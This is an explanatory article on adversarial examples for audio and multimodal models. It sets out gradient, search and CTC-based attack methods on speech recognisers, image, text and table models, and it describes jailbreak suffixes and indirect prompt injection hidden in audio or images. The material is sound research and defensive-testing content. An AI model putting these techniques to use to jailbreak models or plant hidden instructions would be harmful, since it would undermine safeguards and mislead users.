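# Adversarial examples for audio and multimodal models

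## What is an adversarial example, and what does a model receive when it hears?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, or a specific output that the attacker chose. The first famous cases involved image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. A change to the pixels too faint for a person to see made a classifier report an ostrich in a photograph without one. Similarly, faint noise added to a recording of one sentence can make a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, write down a different sentence. Many current models take in text, sound and images together, so an attacker can alter any of these inputs, or several at once.

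### The definition

A digital picture or recording is a list of numbers. Call the original list x and the altered list x'. Then

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The difference δ is the perturbation, and ε is the attack budget, the limit on how large the perturbation may be. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers as a single number. Under the maximum norm, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any one number, so the attacker may change every number by up to ε. Under the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. The formula doesn't depend on what the numbers represent, and *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) uses it for radio signals.

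Some researchers fix the perturbation budget and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the goal within that budget. Others fix the outcome and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which named adversarial examples.

The definition in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, requires that people cannot tell the altered recording from the original. The formula substitutes a norm for that requirement, but the size of the norm does not always match what people hear. Delaying a recording by a thousandth of a second makes no audible difference, yet δ can be as large as the speech itself because nearly every number in the list changes. A soft click in a silent pause can have a small norm and still be easy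 to hear.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the output is the one the attacker picked. The two goals are the same for a voice lock that either accepts or rejects a speaker, since there is only one wrong answer. They differ greatly for a speech recogniser, which can write any sentence. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, remark that getting a recogniser to write "test sentense" for "test sentence" does little to help an attacker, and they counted a success only when the transcript matched the target phrase letter for letter. A looser criterion would give a higher attack success rate for the same recordings.

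Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each input number to get closer to the goal. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may or may not include confidence scores. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also includes grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. According to NIST, white-box tests measure the worst case, while black-box attacks are the most practical. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* that the worst case is realistic when developers publish the weights. An attacker who lacks a model's weights may also build the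 perturbation on another model and hope that it works on the target, which researchers call transfer.

### From spam filters to speech

NIST traces the idea, which is older than the term "adversarial example", to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when two groups showed that altered messages could defeat simple spam filters. In 2013, two more groups independently used gradients to find the alterations. Biggio, Corona and colleagues did so in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which first appeared in 2013 and went online later, and Szegedy and colleagues did so for images.

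Szegedy and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. The perturbations transferred unevenly among six small digit classifiers, with those built on one causing error rates between 2% and 87% on the others.

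Why should a small change do so much more than a large random one? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that bears directly on sound. Take a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input number by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. A perturbation changes the sum by Σ wᵢδᵢ. If the attacker sets each δᵢ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of wᵢ, every term is positive, and the sum rises by

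ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m the average size of a weight. No single number has moved by more than ε, however long the list. Random signs mostly cancel, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. One second of speech at the usual rate has 16,000 numbers, so if the weights are of similar size, the coordinated perturbation moves the neuron about 126 times as far as random noise of the same strength. Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, carried this argument over to audio, where lists are very long: 30 seconds at the 44,100 samples a second common for music make 1.3 million numbers.

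The argument is exact for one linear neuron but much less so for a deep network. NIST mentions a different explanation, that models rely on features of the data that do not match human perception. Theorists are still working on the problem, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Work on adversarial examples in audio began with music. In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) misled networks that sort recordings by genre, and reported that in earlier work they could get any genre label they chose for the same piece. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, produced sounds that devices took as commands but people could not understand. Gong and Poellabauer objected that such sounds are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they do not resemble any legitimate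 speech. The objection is fair, since an adversarial example in the strict sense sounds like an ordinary recording to a listener.

Targeted attacks proved harder on ordinary recordings than on images. Until 2018, the best ones could only make a speech recogniser output phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner then made one output any phrase they chose, using a white-box attack that fed the audio directly to the model, without a loudspeaker or microphone. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) presents new attacks on speech recognisers, also tested offline, on public models rather than deployed systems.

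### One second of speech

A microphone measures air pressure, and a digital recording is the sequence of its readings, called the waveform. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 readings, or samples, per second. In 16-bit audio, each sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767.

Most recognisers convert this list before the neural network receives it. Whisper, a speech recogniser described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is a convenient example because OpenAI published its weights and attack researchers still use it. Its software cuts the waveform into frames of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, so each sample falls into two or three overlapping frames. A window function w fades every frame in and out so that the cuts do not add frequencies of their own.

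The Fourier transform then works out how much of each frequency a frame contains. For frequency number k in frame number u,

X(k, u) = Σ w(l) · x(160u + l) · e^(−2πi·k·l/400), summed over l from 0 to 399

Each X is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of that frequency, and its angle, called the phase, gives where the wave is in its cycle. A frame of 400 samples yields 201 frequencies, from 0 to 8,000 hertz in steps of 40. The software keeps the magnitudes and drops the phases. The frames, placed side by side in time order, form a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment.

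Human hearing separates low pitches more finely than high ones. The mel scale imitates this, and a mel spectrogram pools the 201 frequencies into bands that are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top. Whisper as first released uses 80. With triangular weights M_b(k) for band b,

S(b, u) = log Σ M_b(k) · |X(k, u)|², summed over k

The logarithm is there because people judge loudness by ratios. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) sets out the same chain for Whisper, from window to logarithm, with small differences in notation. For one second of sound, with a little padding at the ends, the count of numbers goes up before it comes down:

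| Stage | Numbers per second of speech |
|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 |
| Overlapping frames | 100 × 400 = 40,000 |
| Spectrogram | 100 × 201 = 20,100 |
| Mel spectrogram | 100 × 80 = 8,000 |

A mel spectrogram contains half as many numbers as the waveform it is computed from, so many different waveforms must share the same one. The simplest example is a recording and a copy with the sign of every sample reversed, which have the same magnitudes. The loss of information comes from dropping the phase and pooling the frequencies into bands. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) attributes the loss partly to the Fourier transform itself, which is not quite right, because inverting the transform recovers the frame.

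Converting audio into a model's input discards information, which both limits and helps an attacker. A perturbation that alters only the discarded information never reaches the model, however loud it is. But an attacker can also change how a recording sounds to people while leaving the model's input nearly the same. Abdullah and colleagues used this to make more than 20,000 recordings that sounded like noise to people but were processed as speech by the models. They reported successful attacks on all twelve speech and speaker recognition models they tested, and argued that a more robust neural network would help little because its input is virtually identical with and without the attack.

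Whisper's encoder, the part that turns an input into internal vectors, takes the mel spectrogram in chunks of 30 seconds and halves the number of time steps, which leaves 50 vectors a second. A decoder then writes the transcript from these vectors piece by piece, as *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) summarises it. Many older recognisers apply one more transform to the mel bands and keep only a dozen or a few dozen numbers per frame. The one Carlini and Wagner attacked works at 50 frames a second. Some networks learn directly from the raw waveform.

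### How loud is a perturbation?

Decibels express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The difference in decibels between two amplitudes A and B is 20 · log₁₀(A/B), so every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude. For two powers, the difference is 10 · log₁₀ of their ratio, which gives the same value because power is proportional to the square of amplitude.

Carlini and Wagner compare the largest value in the perturbation with the largest value in the speech. On average, their first method needed a perturbation whose peak was 31 decibels below the speech peak, or about 2.8% of its amplitude (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028). They liken the difference to that between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking in it.

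Much of the literature instead gives the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the whole sound relative to the power of the whole perturbation:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log₁₀(Σxᵢ² / Σδᵢ²)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter perturbation. Kereliuk and colleagues cite a ratio of 26.8 decibels for their music attack, which means the perturbation's average amplitude is about 4.6% of the music's. This ratio compares average power, so it is not interchangeable with a measure that compares peaks. Speech has tall peaks and long quiet stretches, while a perturbation may stay at a steady level. Suppose a recording peaks at 20,000 with an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 2,000, and the perturbation peaks at 564 with an average of 282. The perturbation's peak is 31 decibels below the recording's, but the signal-to-noise ratio is only 17 decibels.

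### Which models listen, and who is attacking?

A sound classifier assigns a recording to one of a fixed set of labels, such as a musical genre or a speaker's emotion. A speech recogniser transcribes what someone said. A speaker recogniser either picks the speaker from a list of known people or checks whether the voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) separates adversarial examples against such systems from spoofing, in which an impostor plays back a recording of the victim's voice or synthesises it.

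An audio-language model is a large language model that takes sound as well as text, and can answer questions about a recording or follow spoken instructions. An omni-modal model also takes images or video. Both produce open-ended outputs, so an attacker may aim for a false answer, a forbidden answer, or an action the model takes with a connected tool.

With these models, it matters a great deal who the attacker is. Sometimes the attacker is the user, who wants the model to answer something its developers trained it to refuse. An input designed to do this is called a jailbreak. The user controls the whole input, both the written question and the sound, and needs to deceive only the model, so a perturbation that any listener would notice may still work.

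A third party has a harder task because they control only the recording. In indirect prompt injection, they hide an instruction in a podcast or voice message and depend on an unsuspecting user to give it to a model. The user may listen to the recording first, so the change should be hard to hear, and it has to work with whatever question the user types. Kapoor and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, in which harmless text accompanies a manipulated image or sound and the model acts on the instruction hidden inside it.

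The third party may not even be able to supply a file. *Cocaine Noodles*, an early study of garbled voice commands, assumes an attacker who can only place a loudspeaker where people carry their phones. Abdullah and colleagues put the loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from the device, with the owner within earshot but not listening for an attack. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) divides attacks on hearing into digital attacks, which alter the waveform in a file, and physical attacks, which must pass through the air. An attacker who plays a perturbation over live speech cannot compute δ for a sentence that the speaker has not yet said, so the attacker needs a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on many different inputs.

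## Which attack methods carry over between images, sound, text and tables?

An attack works by raising or lowering a number, usually the loss L(x, y), which is small when the model's output for input x matches the answer y and large when it doesn't. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, either to raise the loss for the correct answer y (untargeted) or to lower it for a chosen answer t (targeted). This applies whether x holds pixels or air pressure measurements. Data types differ in whether a small change to the input is possible at all, and in whether the changed input still counts as a picture, a recording, a sentence or a valid record.

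### Three methods that follow the gradient

The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number for every input number, positive where raising that input raises the loss and negative where lowering it does. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, reads only the signs and takes one step of the largest permitted size:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label t and subtracts the step. Suppose the gradient for three audio samples is 0.8, −0.03 and 0.001, and ε is 50. An untargeted attack changes the samples by +50, −50 and +50. Changing the third sample barely affects the loss, but the maximum norm limits each sample separately, so changing it doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The Euclidean norm limits the combined change to all samples, so the best single step is proportional to the gradient. The documentation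 for *art.attacks.evasion*, the attack module of the open-source Python library Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, therefore drops the word "sign" and lists a "fast gradient method" for several norms.

A single gradient step takes little computation and is often enough to fool a classifier. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. A shallow classifier then got 99.9% of them wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. For a purely linear classifier, the step is the worst perturbation possible within the limit ε, and it raised the error rate of one that separated threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

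In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps of size α and looks at the gradient again after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the input to the nearest point within the budget. Under the maximum norm, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start from x plus a random perturbation within the budget.
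2. Compute the gradient and move every number by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Pull back every number that has strayed more than ε from its original. With ε at 100, a sample that began at 5,000 and has drifted to 5,130 returns to 5,100.
4. Clip any number that has left the valid range, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel.
5. Repeat from step 2, then restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

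In tests on images, the starting point of a gradient attack seems to have little effect on the loss it reaches. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted an attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations, typically at right angles to one another, but their losses were closely similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist. Their evidence comes from two small image datasets. Evaluators have since hedged against the conjecture being wrong by using AutoAttack, a bundle in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that runs several gradient attacks and a search that uses no gradient.

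Both methods fix the budget first. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack on image classifiers instead looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and turns the goal into a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x') = max( largest Z(x')ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x')ₜ ; −κ )

Here Z(x')ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i. The penalty f falls as the score for the target class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once t leads by a margin κ. The first term pulls the perturbation towards zero, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the optimal solution is to leave the input unchanged, so the attack fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than necessary. A binary search over c finds a value in between, which means running the whole optimisation several times. In the library's variant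 that minimises the number of changed entries, the attack repeatedly freezes the entries with the least effect until only a small set can still change.

The two approaches mix easily. Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, attacked speech recognisers to make spoken puzzles that people can solve and bots cannot. They minimised

−c₁ · L(x + δ, y) + c₂ · ‖δ‖₂

by projected gradient descent, while also holding every sample within ε of the original. The first term increases the transcription error and the second keeps the perturbation quiet. In their tests, five speech recognisers and three commercial transcription services all made significant errors on the result, although the puzzles cost human users some ease of use.

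### Why small coordinated changes add up

The sign in these formulas puts the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues to work: on a linear model with n weights of equal size m, a perturbation that matches every sign moves the score by εmn. With random signs, each of the n terms in the sum is +εm or −εm with equal probability. The average of the sum is then zero, but a single draw rarely lands exactly there. Each term has variance ε²m², the n variances add up to nε²m², and the typical movement is the square root of that, εm√n. Dividing one by the other gives

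εmn / (εm√n) = √n

| Input | Numbers (n) | Advantage over random signs (√n) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | about 388 |
| One second of audio at 16,000 samples | 16,000 | about 126 |
| Table row with 20 columns | 20 | about 4.5 |

The advantage is Σ|wᵢ| divided by √(Σwᵢ²), which equals √n only when all the weights are the same size. Real weights differ. If they follow a bell curve, the advantage is about 80% of √n, or roughly 310, 101 and 3.6 for the three inputs. If a single column has nearly all the weight, as income might in a credit model, the advantage shrinks to almost 1. An attacker on a short table row therefore can't count on many invisible changes adding up, and usually has to change a few columns noticeably.

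The √n arithmetic is only a rough guide to deep networks. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* still described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its assumption. Many networks are linear in patches, with a bend wherever one patch meets the next. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its fast-gradient version would lie in the same patch. They did not, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues had also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the starting gradient. The attack still works across bends because the loss can keep rising through them, and projected gradient descent also recomputes the gradient at each step.

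### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation v has to work on a whole collection of inputs, whereas the methods so far compute a new δ for each one. The usual procedure builds v from ordinary attacks. The attacker starts with v = 0 and goes through the inputs one by one. If the model still answers correctly on x + v, an ordinary attack finds a small extra change that makes the model answer wrongly. The attacker adds this change to v and projects the sum back into the budget. The attacker repeats the passes through the collection until v misleads the model on a set share of the inputs. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers a dozen attacks for the inner step.

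For fixed-size images, the universal perturbation v has the same shape as every input. Recordings vary in length, so an attacker has to trim v, repeat it or apply it to only part of the sound. The counterpart in text is one string of tokens that works when attached to many different prompts.

The constraints on a table's rows determine whether the same shift v can be added to all of them. If the constraints are linear equations, Ax = b, then A(x + v) = b + Av, so adding v keeps every valid row valid exactly when Av = 0. This guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear relations, range limits or categories, where the same shift may keep one row valid and make another invalid.

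### Searching without gradients

When a model has no useful gradients, or an attacker can't access them, three families of search methods use repeated queries instead. They differ in how much information they get from each response.

A score-based search uses the confidence values that come with the answer. The most literal version estimates each gradient entry by nudging one number up and down by a small h:

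∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. A full estimate costs two queries per number: 40 for the table row, 32,000 for the second of audio and 301,056 for the image, and all that buys a single step. Practical methods economise. Zeroth-order optimisation, a gradient-free variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack, updates selected coordinates and can start on a shrunken image. The simple black-box attack (SimBA) picks one pixel or one frequency pattern at a time, tries a step each way and keeps whichever lowers the correct answer's probability. The square attack changes whole square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. Squares suit pictures because neighbouring pixels belong together, and the natural equivalent in a waveform is a run of consecutive samples.

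If the model returns only its final answer, most small changes produce no visible effect, so an attack has no slope to follow. A decision-based search instead starts from an obviously different input that the model already gets wrong. It repeatedly halves the line between that input and the original to find the boundary where the answer flips. It then alternates sideways steps with steps towards the original, keeping only points that the model still gets wrong, and ends up with an input close to the original. This can take many queries. For Sign-OPT, one such attack, the library's default limit is 20,000 queries, and its documentation recommends 40,000 for targeted attacks.

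Evolutionary search keeps a population of altered inputs, scores each with a fitness function, combines the best, adds random mutations and repeats. The fitness function doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can measure almost anything. The pixel attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses such a search to change a few pixels. Kapoor and colleagues describe a version for speech recognisers in which fitness is either the difference from the original transcript or the similarity to a target transcript, so the same search can aim for any wrong transcript or a specific one. Each member of the population takes one query per generation, so the total number of queries is the population size times the number of generations.

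### What changes for sound

For a sound classifier, the waveform can go straight into the formulas above. A speech recogniser needs three additions.

Attacking a speech recognition model requires a loss that scores a whole sentence instead of the single label a classifier gives. The letters in a transcript have no fixed position in the recording, so the loss must work without specifying in advance which moment produced each letter.

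The gradient also has to reach the waveform. The network receives a mel spectrogram S, and its own gradient stops there. The chain rule carries it further:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · ∇ₛL

where J collects the derivatives of every spectrogram entry with respect to every sample. Every step from the window to the logarithm has a derivative, so software can compute the product if someone has written these steps in a form it can trace. Rounding is a different matter. When the attacker saves the result as 16-bit audio, a change of less than half a unit in a whole-numbered sample disappears, so the attacker has to check success on the saved file. Compression to MP3 rounds more heavily, and Hossen and Hei note that some attacks make the perturbation survive it by including the compression in the optimisation.

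Third, the perturbation limit ε is a poor measure of what a person hears, so the attacker needs to include a measure of audibility in the objective or vary the limit with the loudness of the speech.

An attacker can also alter the spectrogram as if it were a greyscale image, using the same mathematics as an image attack. Someone must still find a recording that produces the altered spectrogram, and there may not be one. Some image methods make no sense for sound. Kapoor and colleagues list rotations, warps, colour shifts and small patches among the attacks on images. A rotated photograph is still recognisable, but rotating a spectrogram turns time into pitch, and a waveform has nothing to rotate. A patch carries over better, as a short burst of sound.

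### Text has no small steps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. Projected gradient descent can run on embeddings because they are ordinary numbers, but the result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens and so doesn't correspond to any text. An attacker who types text can only submit real tokens, and rounding to the nearest one often gives back the original word.

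Attacks on text therefore use the gradient to choose among swaps. HotFlip, which Kapoor and colleagues call a breakthrough, did this for single characters. Write e_a for the embedding of the current token and e_b for that of a candidate. To first order, the swap changes the loss by

(e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑL

where ∇ₑL is the gradient at that position. One gradient computation therefore ranks every candidate at every position. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is 640,000 possible swaps, far too many to test one at a time. The ranking is only an estimate, because a swap is a long jump and the formula assumes a short step.

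Greedy coordinate gradient deals with that inaccuracy. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens for each position, runs the model on a random selection of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the swap with the best actual loss, and repeats. The method searched for a suffix that jailbreaks a chat model. Kapoor and colleagues report that the suffixes worked on many prompts and transferred to commercial systems whose weights the attackers did not have.

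Such a suffix can look like gibberish, which doesn't matter when the user is the attacker. But a film review altered to fool a classifier should still read like the original. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the prediction changes, then replaces the most important words with others of similar meaning. A genetic algorithm can make similar substitutions using a population of candidate sentences, and neither method needs a gradient. In these attacks, the size of the change is the number of words changed and the loss of meaning, not a norm of δ.

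Researchers are also applying newer image methods to text. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) surveyed attacks that use diffusion models, which turn noise into data step by step. One image attack traces a picture back to noise that could have produced it, alters that noise and generates a plausible new picture from it. They found 18 papers of this general kind on image classifiers and only four on text. Their evaluation criteria include perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity plays roughly the same role for text as a measure of audibility does for sound, although an altered sentence can be fluent and still have a different meaning.

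### A table row has to stay valid

An attack on a table cannot change every value freely, even though a row is already a short list of numbers. A loan applicant cannot change their age. Marital status may be stored as 1, 2 or 3, so a value of 1.3 is meaningless. Some columns also depend on others. A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, charged monthly, has an instalment of about 332. If the applicant lowers the amount to 9,000 with the same term and rate, they must also lower the instalment to about 299, or the row will be inconsistent.

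*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a benchmark built around these restrictions. In its threat model, a monitoring system quarantines any row that breaks a rule, so the attack on that row fails. The attacker may also be unaware of columns that the operator computes internally and adds before the row reaches the model.

Their attack, the constrained adaptive attack, has two parts. The first is a version of projected gradient descent that also counts broken rules. In simplified form it maximises

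L(x + δ, y) − Σⱼ vⱼ(x + δ)

where vⱼ measures by how much the row violates rule j and is zero when the row obeys it. Projection steps repair what they can. Some rules have no usable derivative, and gradients get stuck on others, so the second part is an evolutionary search whose fitness combines the model's error, the size of the perturbation and the violations.

Simonetto and colleagues ran the attack on five kinds of neural network in each of five tasks. The ranges below cover the five networks after ordinary training.

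| Task | Columns | Rules | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet detection | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Credit scoring | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Malware detection | 24,222 | 7 | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Phishing detection | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |

By the √n argument, the malware data, with 24,222 columns, should be by far the easiest target, but the attack barely reduced accuracy there. Credit scoring has only 28 columns, yet four of its five networks fell below 8% accuracy. According to Simonetto and colleagues, most of the malware columns appear in every rule, so an attacker can hardly change one without affecting the others. The number of rules matters less than how much they restrict the attacker. Botnet detection has 360 rules, and one network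 still dropped from 96.0% accuracy to zero. The datasets and networks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, but it does show that the number of columns alone is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work.

Testers who ignore the rules get misleading results. A model looks weaker than it is if they count invalid rows as successful attacks, and stronger if they count them as failures, because the attack was searching among rows that the operator would throw out. Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness. Among networks with ordinary training, they found no relation between resistance to an unconstrained attack and resistance to one that keeps rows valid, so testers can't use the unconstrained attack to rank those networks.

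Many tabular systems use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree branches by comparing a column's value with a threshold, so its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds. The gradient is therefore zero or undefined, and gradient-based attacks can't use it to work out how to change the input. An attacker with access to the tree can instead read the thresholds and push a value just past one of them.

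### What a library accepts and what an attacker can use

On the welcome page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the developers claim support for all data types and name images, tables, audio and video, but not text. This claim is about which input formats the toolbox accepts. Most of the general attacks take an array of numbers and return another of the same shape, which may not be a valid table row. For example, an attack on a 20-column loan record could return a marital status of 1.3 and an instalment that doesn't match the loan.

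As of June 2026, the library partly supports realistic attacks on tables. Its fast gradient and projected gradient attacks accept a mask that holds chosen entries fixed, and a separate ε for each entry. A tester can freeze an applicant's age and allow more movement in the loan amount than in the interest rate. The standard Carlini-Wagner, square and universal attacks take no mask, and none of the general attacks has a setting for rules that link columns. LowProFool, which the library includes for tables, weights changes by each column's importance, but Simonetto and colleagues list the work behind it among studies that often ignore even a column's type.

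Three classes in the list are specific to speech recognisers. One implements the Carlini-Wagner audio attack, and the other two implement attacks that hide the perturbation below what people can hear. The list has no word-swapping attack on sentences, but it does include an attack on malware detectors that read a program byte by byte. This attack handles discrete data much as a text attack must. It follows the gradient in embedding space, maps the result back to the nearest real byte, and changes only regions of the file that can be altered without breaking the program.

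In the table below, "direct" means that the published method produces a usable adversarial example when given the data as numbers, "adapted" means that it needs an extra component, and "unsuitable" means that its basic step makes no sense for the data. The ratings are for realistic attacks. Any method marked "adapted" for numerical data would still run in a library without the extra component.

| Method | Images | Waveforms | Spectrograms | Text | Tables |
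|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Direct: pixels allow small steps | Direct for classifiers; adapted for recognisers, which need a sequence loss | Adapted: the result must become sound again | Unsuitable: one small step reaches no new token | Unsuitable if columns are linked: a single step repairs nothing |
| Projected gradient descent | Direct: clipping keeps pixels valid | Adapted: sequence loss and traceable front end for recognisers | Adapted: must stay close to a real recording | Adapted: search embeddings, then return to tokens | Adapted: penalties and repairs for broken rules; unsuitable for trees |
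| Carlini-Wagner penalty | Direct: the norm roughly tracks visibility | Adapted: sequence loss, and ideally a measure of audibility | Adapted: the norm should apply to the final sound | Adapted: penalise lost meaning, then return to tokens | Adapted: add rule violations to the penalty; unsuitable for trees |
| Universal perturbation | Direct: all inputs share one shape | Adapted: recordings differ in length and timing | Adapted: length, timing and return to sound | Adapted: one string attached to many prompts | Adapted: the shift must keep every row valid |
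| Score-based search | Direct, but costly in queries | Direct for classifiers; adapted for recognisers, which may return no scores | Adapted: rebuild the sound before each query | Adapted: delete or swap words and compare scores | Adapted: propose valid rows only |
| Decision-based search | Direct: pictures can blend gradually | Adapted: needs a rule for when a transcript counts as wrong | Adapted: blends must become sound before each query | Adapted: undo word swaps one by one, since sentences do not blend | Adapted: blended rows may break rules |
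| Evolutionary search | Direct: mutate pixels | Direct for classifiers; adapted for recognisers, with a fitness based on transcripts | Adapted: score the rebuilt sound | Adapted: mutate by swapping similar words | Adapted: include validity in the fitness |
| Gradient-ranked token swaps | Unsuitable: pixels have no vocabulary | Unsuitable: samples have no vocabulary | Unsuitable: energies have no vocabulary | Direct: designed for tokens | Adapted: categorical columns only, with linked columns updated |

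## How is a recording altered so that a speech recogniser writes something else?

To make an image classifier choose a particular category, an attacker only has to raise that category's score above the rest. A speech recogniser can write any sentence, so it has too many possible outputs to score one by one. Instead, it builds the transcript from letters or parts of words. An attacker who wants a particular sentence has to get every piece right and in order, although the pieces have no fixed place in the recording. This difference also limits which tools testers can borrow from image research. According to *TransferBreaker* (2026), two of the four attacks in the AutoAttack bundle have no counterpart for recognisers, because one needs a ranking of class scores and the other a boundary between classes.

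### A loss for a whole sentence

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, which divides a recording into 50 frames a second. For each frame it outputs a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank", written here as a dash. One second of sound therefore has 28⁵⁰ possible symbol sequences, about 10⁷². Merging identical neighbouring symbols and then deleting the blanks turns a sequence into text.

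- t t o o o – becomes "to"
- t t o – o o becomes "too"

A speaker can hold a vowel for many frames without adding letters to the transcript, and a real double letter needs a blank in the middle. Many sequences collapse to the same text, and each of them is called an alignment of that text with the sound. Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, adds up the probabilities of all the alignments. If p_u(s) is the probability of symbol s in frame u, then

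P(t | x) = Σ p₁(π₁) · p₂(π₂) · … · p_N(π_N), summed over all alignments π of the text t

L(x, t) = −log P(t | x)

Take a recording of only three frames, with these probabilities:

| Frame | a | t | – |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments collapse to "at". The alignment `a – t` has probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.196, `a a t` and `a t t` have 0.147 each, and `a t –` and `– a t` have 0.042 each. These probabilities add up to 0.574, so the loss for "at" is −ln 0.574, or about 0.56. A real recording has far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the total quickly by reusing partial sums.

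Developers train recognisers with this loss because their transcripts don't record when each letter was spoken. An attacker needs it for the same reason.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame, then merges consecutive repeats and removes blank symbols to produce a transcript. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and compares their total probabilities, which is slower and usually more accurate. The two methods can produce different transcripts from the same recording, so an attack may work under one and fail under the other.

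### Forcing a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner looked for the quietest perturbation that makes DeepSpeech write the target exactly. A gradient can't follow a yes-or-no condition such as "the transcript matches", so they put the CTC loss in its place. Their measure of loudness depends on the perturbation's peak, but an optimiser that minimises a peak directly tends to swing back and forth around a solution without settling. They therefore minimised the total energy of the perturbation and treated the peak as a limit:

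minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ no higher than τ decibels relative to the speech

1. Set τ high enough that a solution is easy to find.
2. Follow the gradient until DeepSpeech writes the target.
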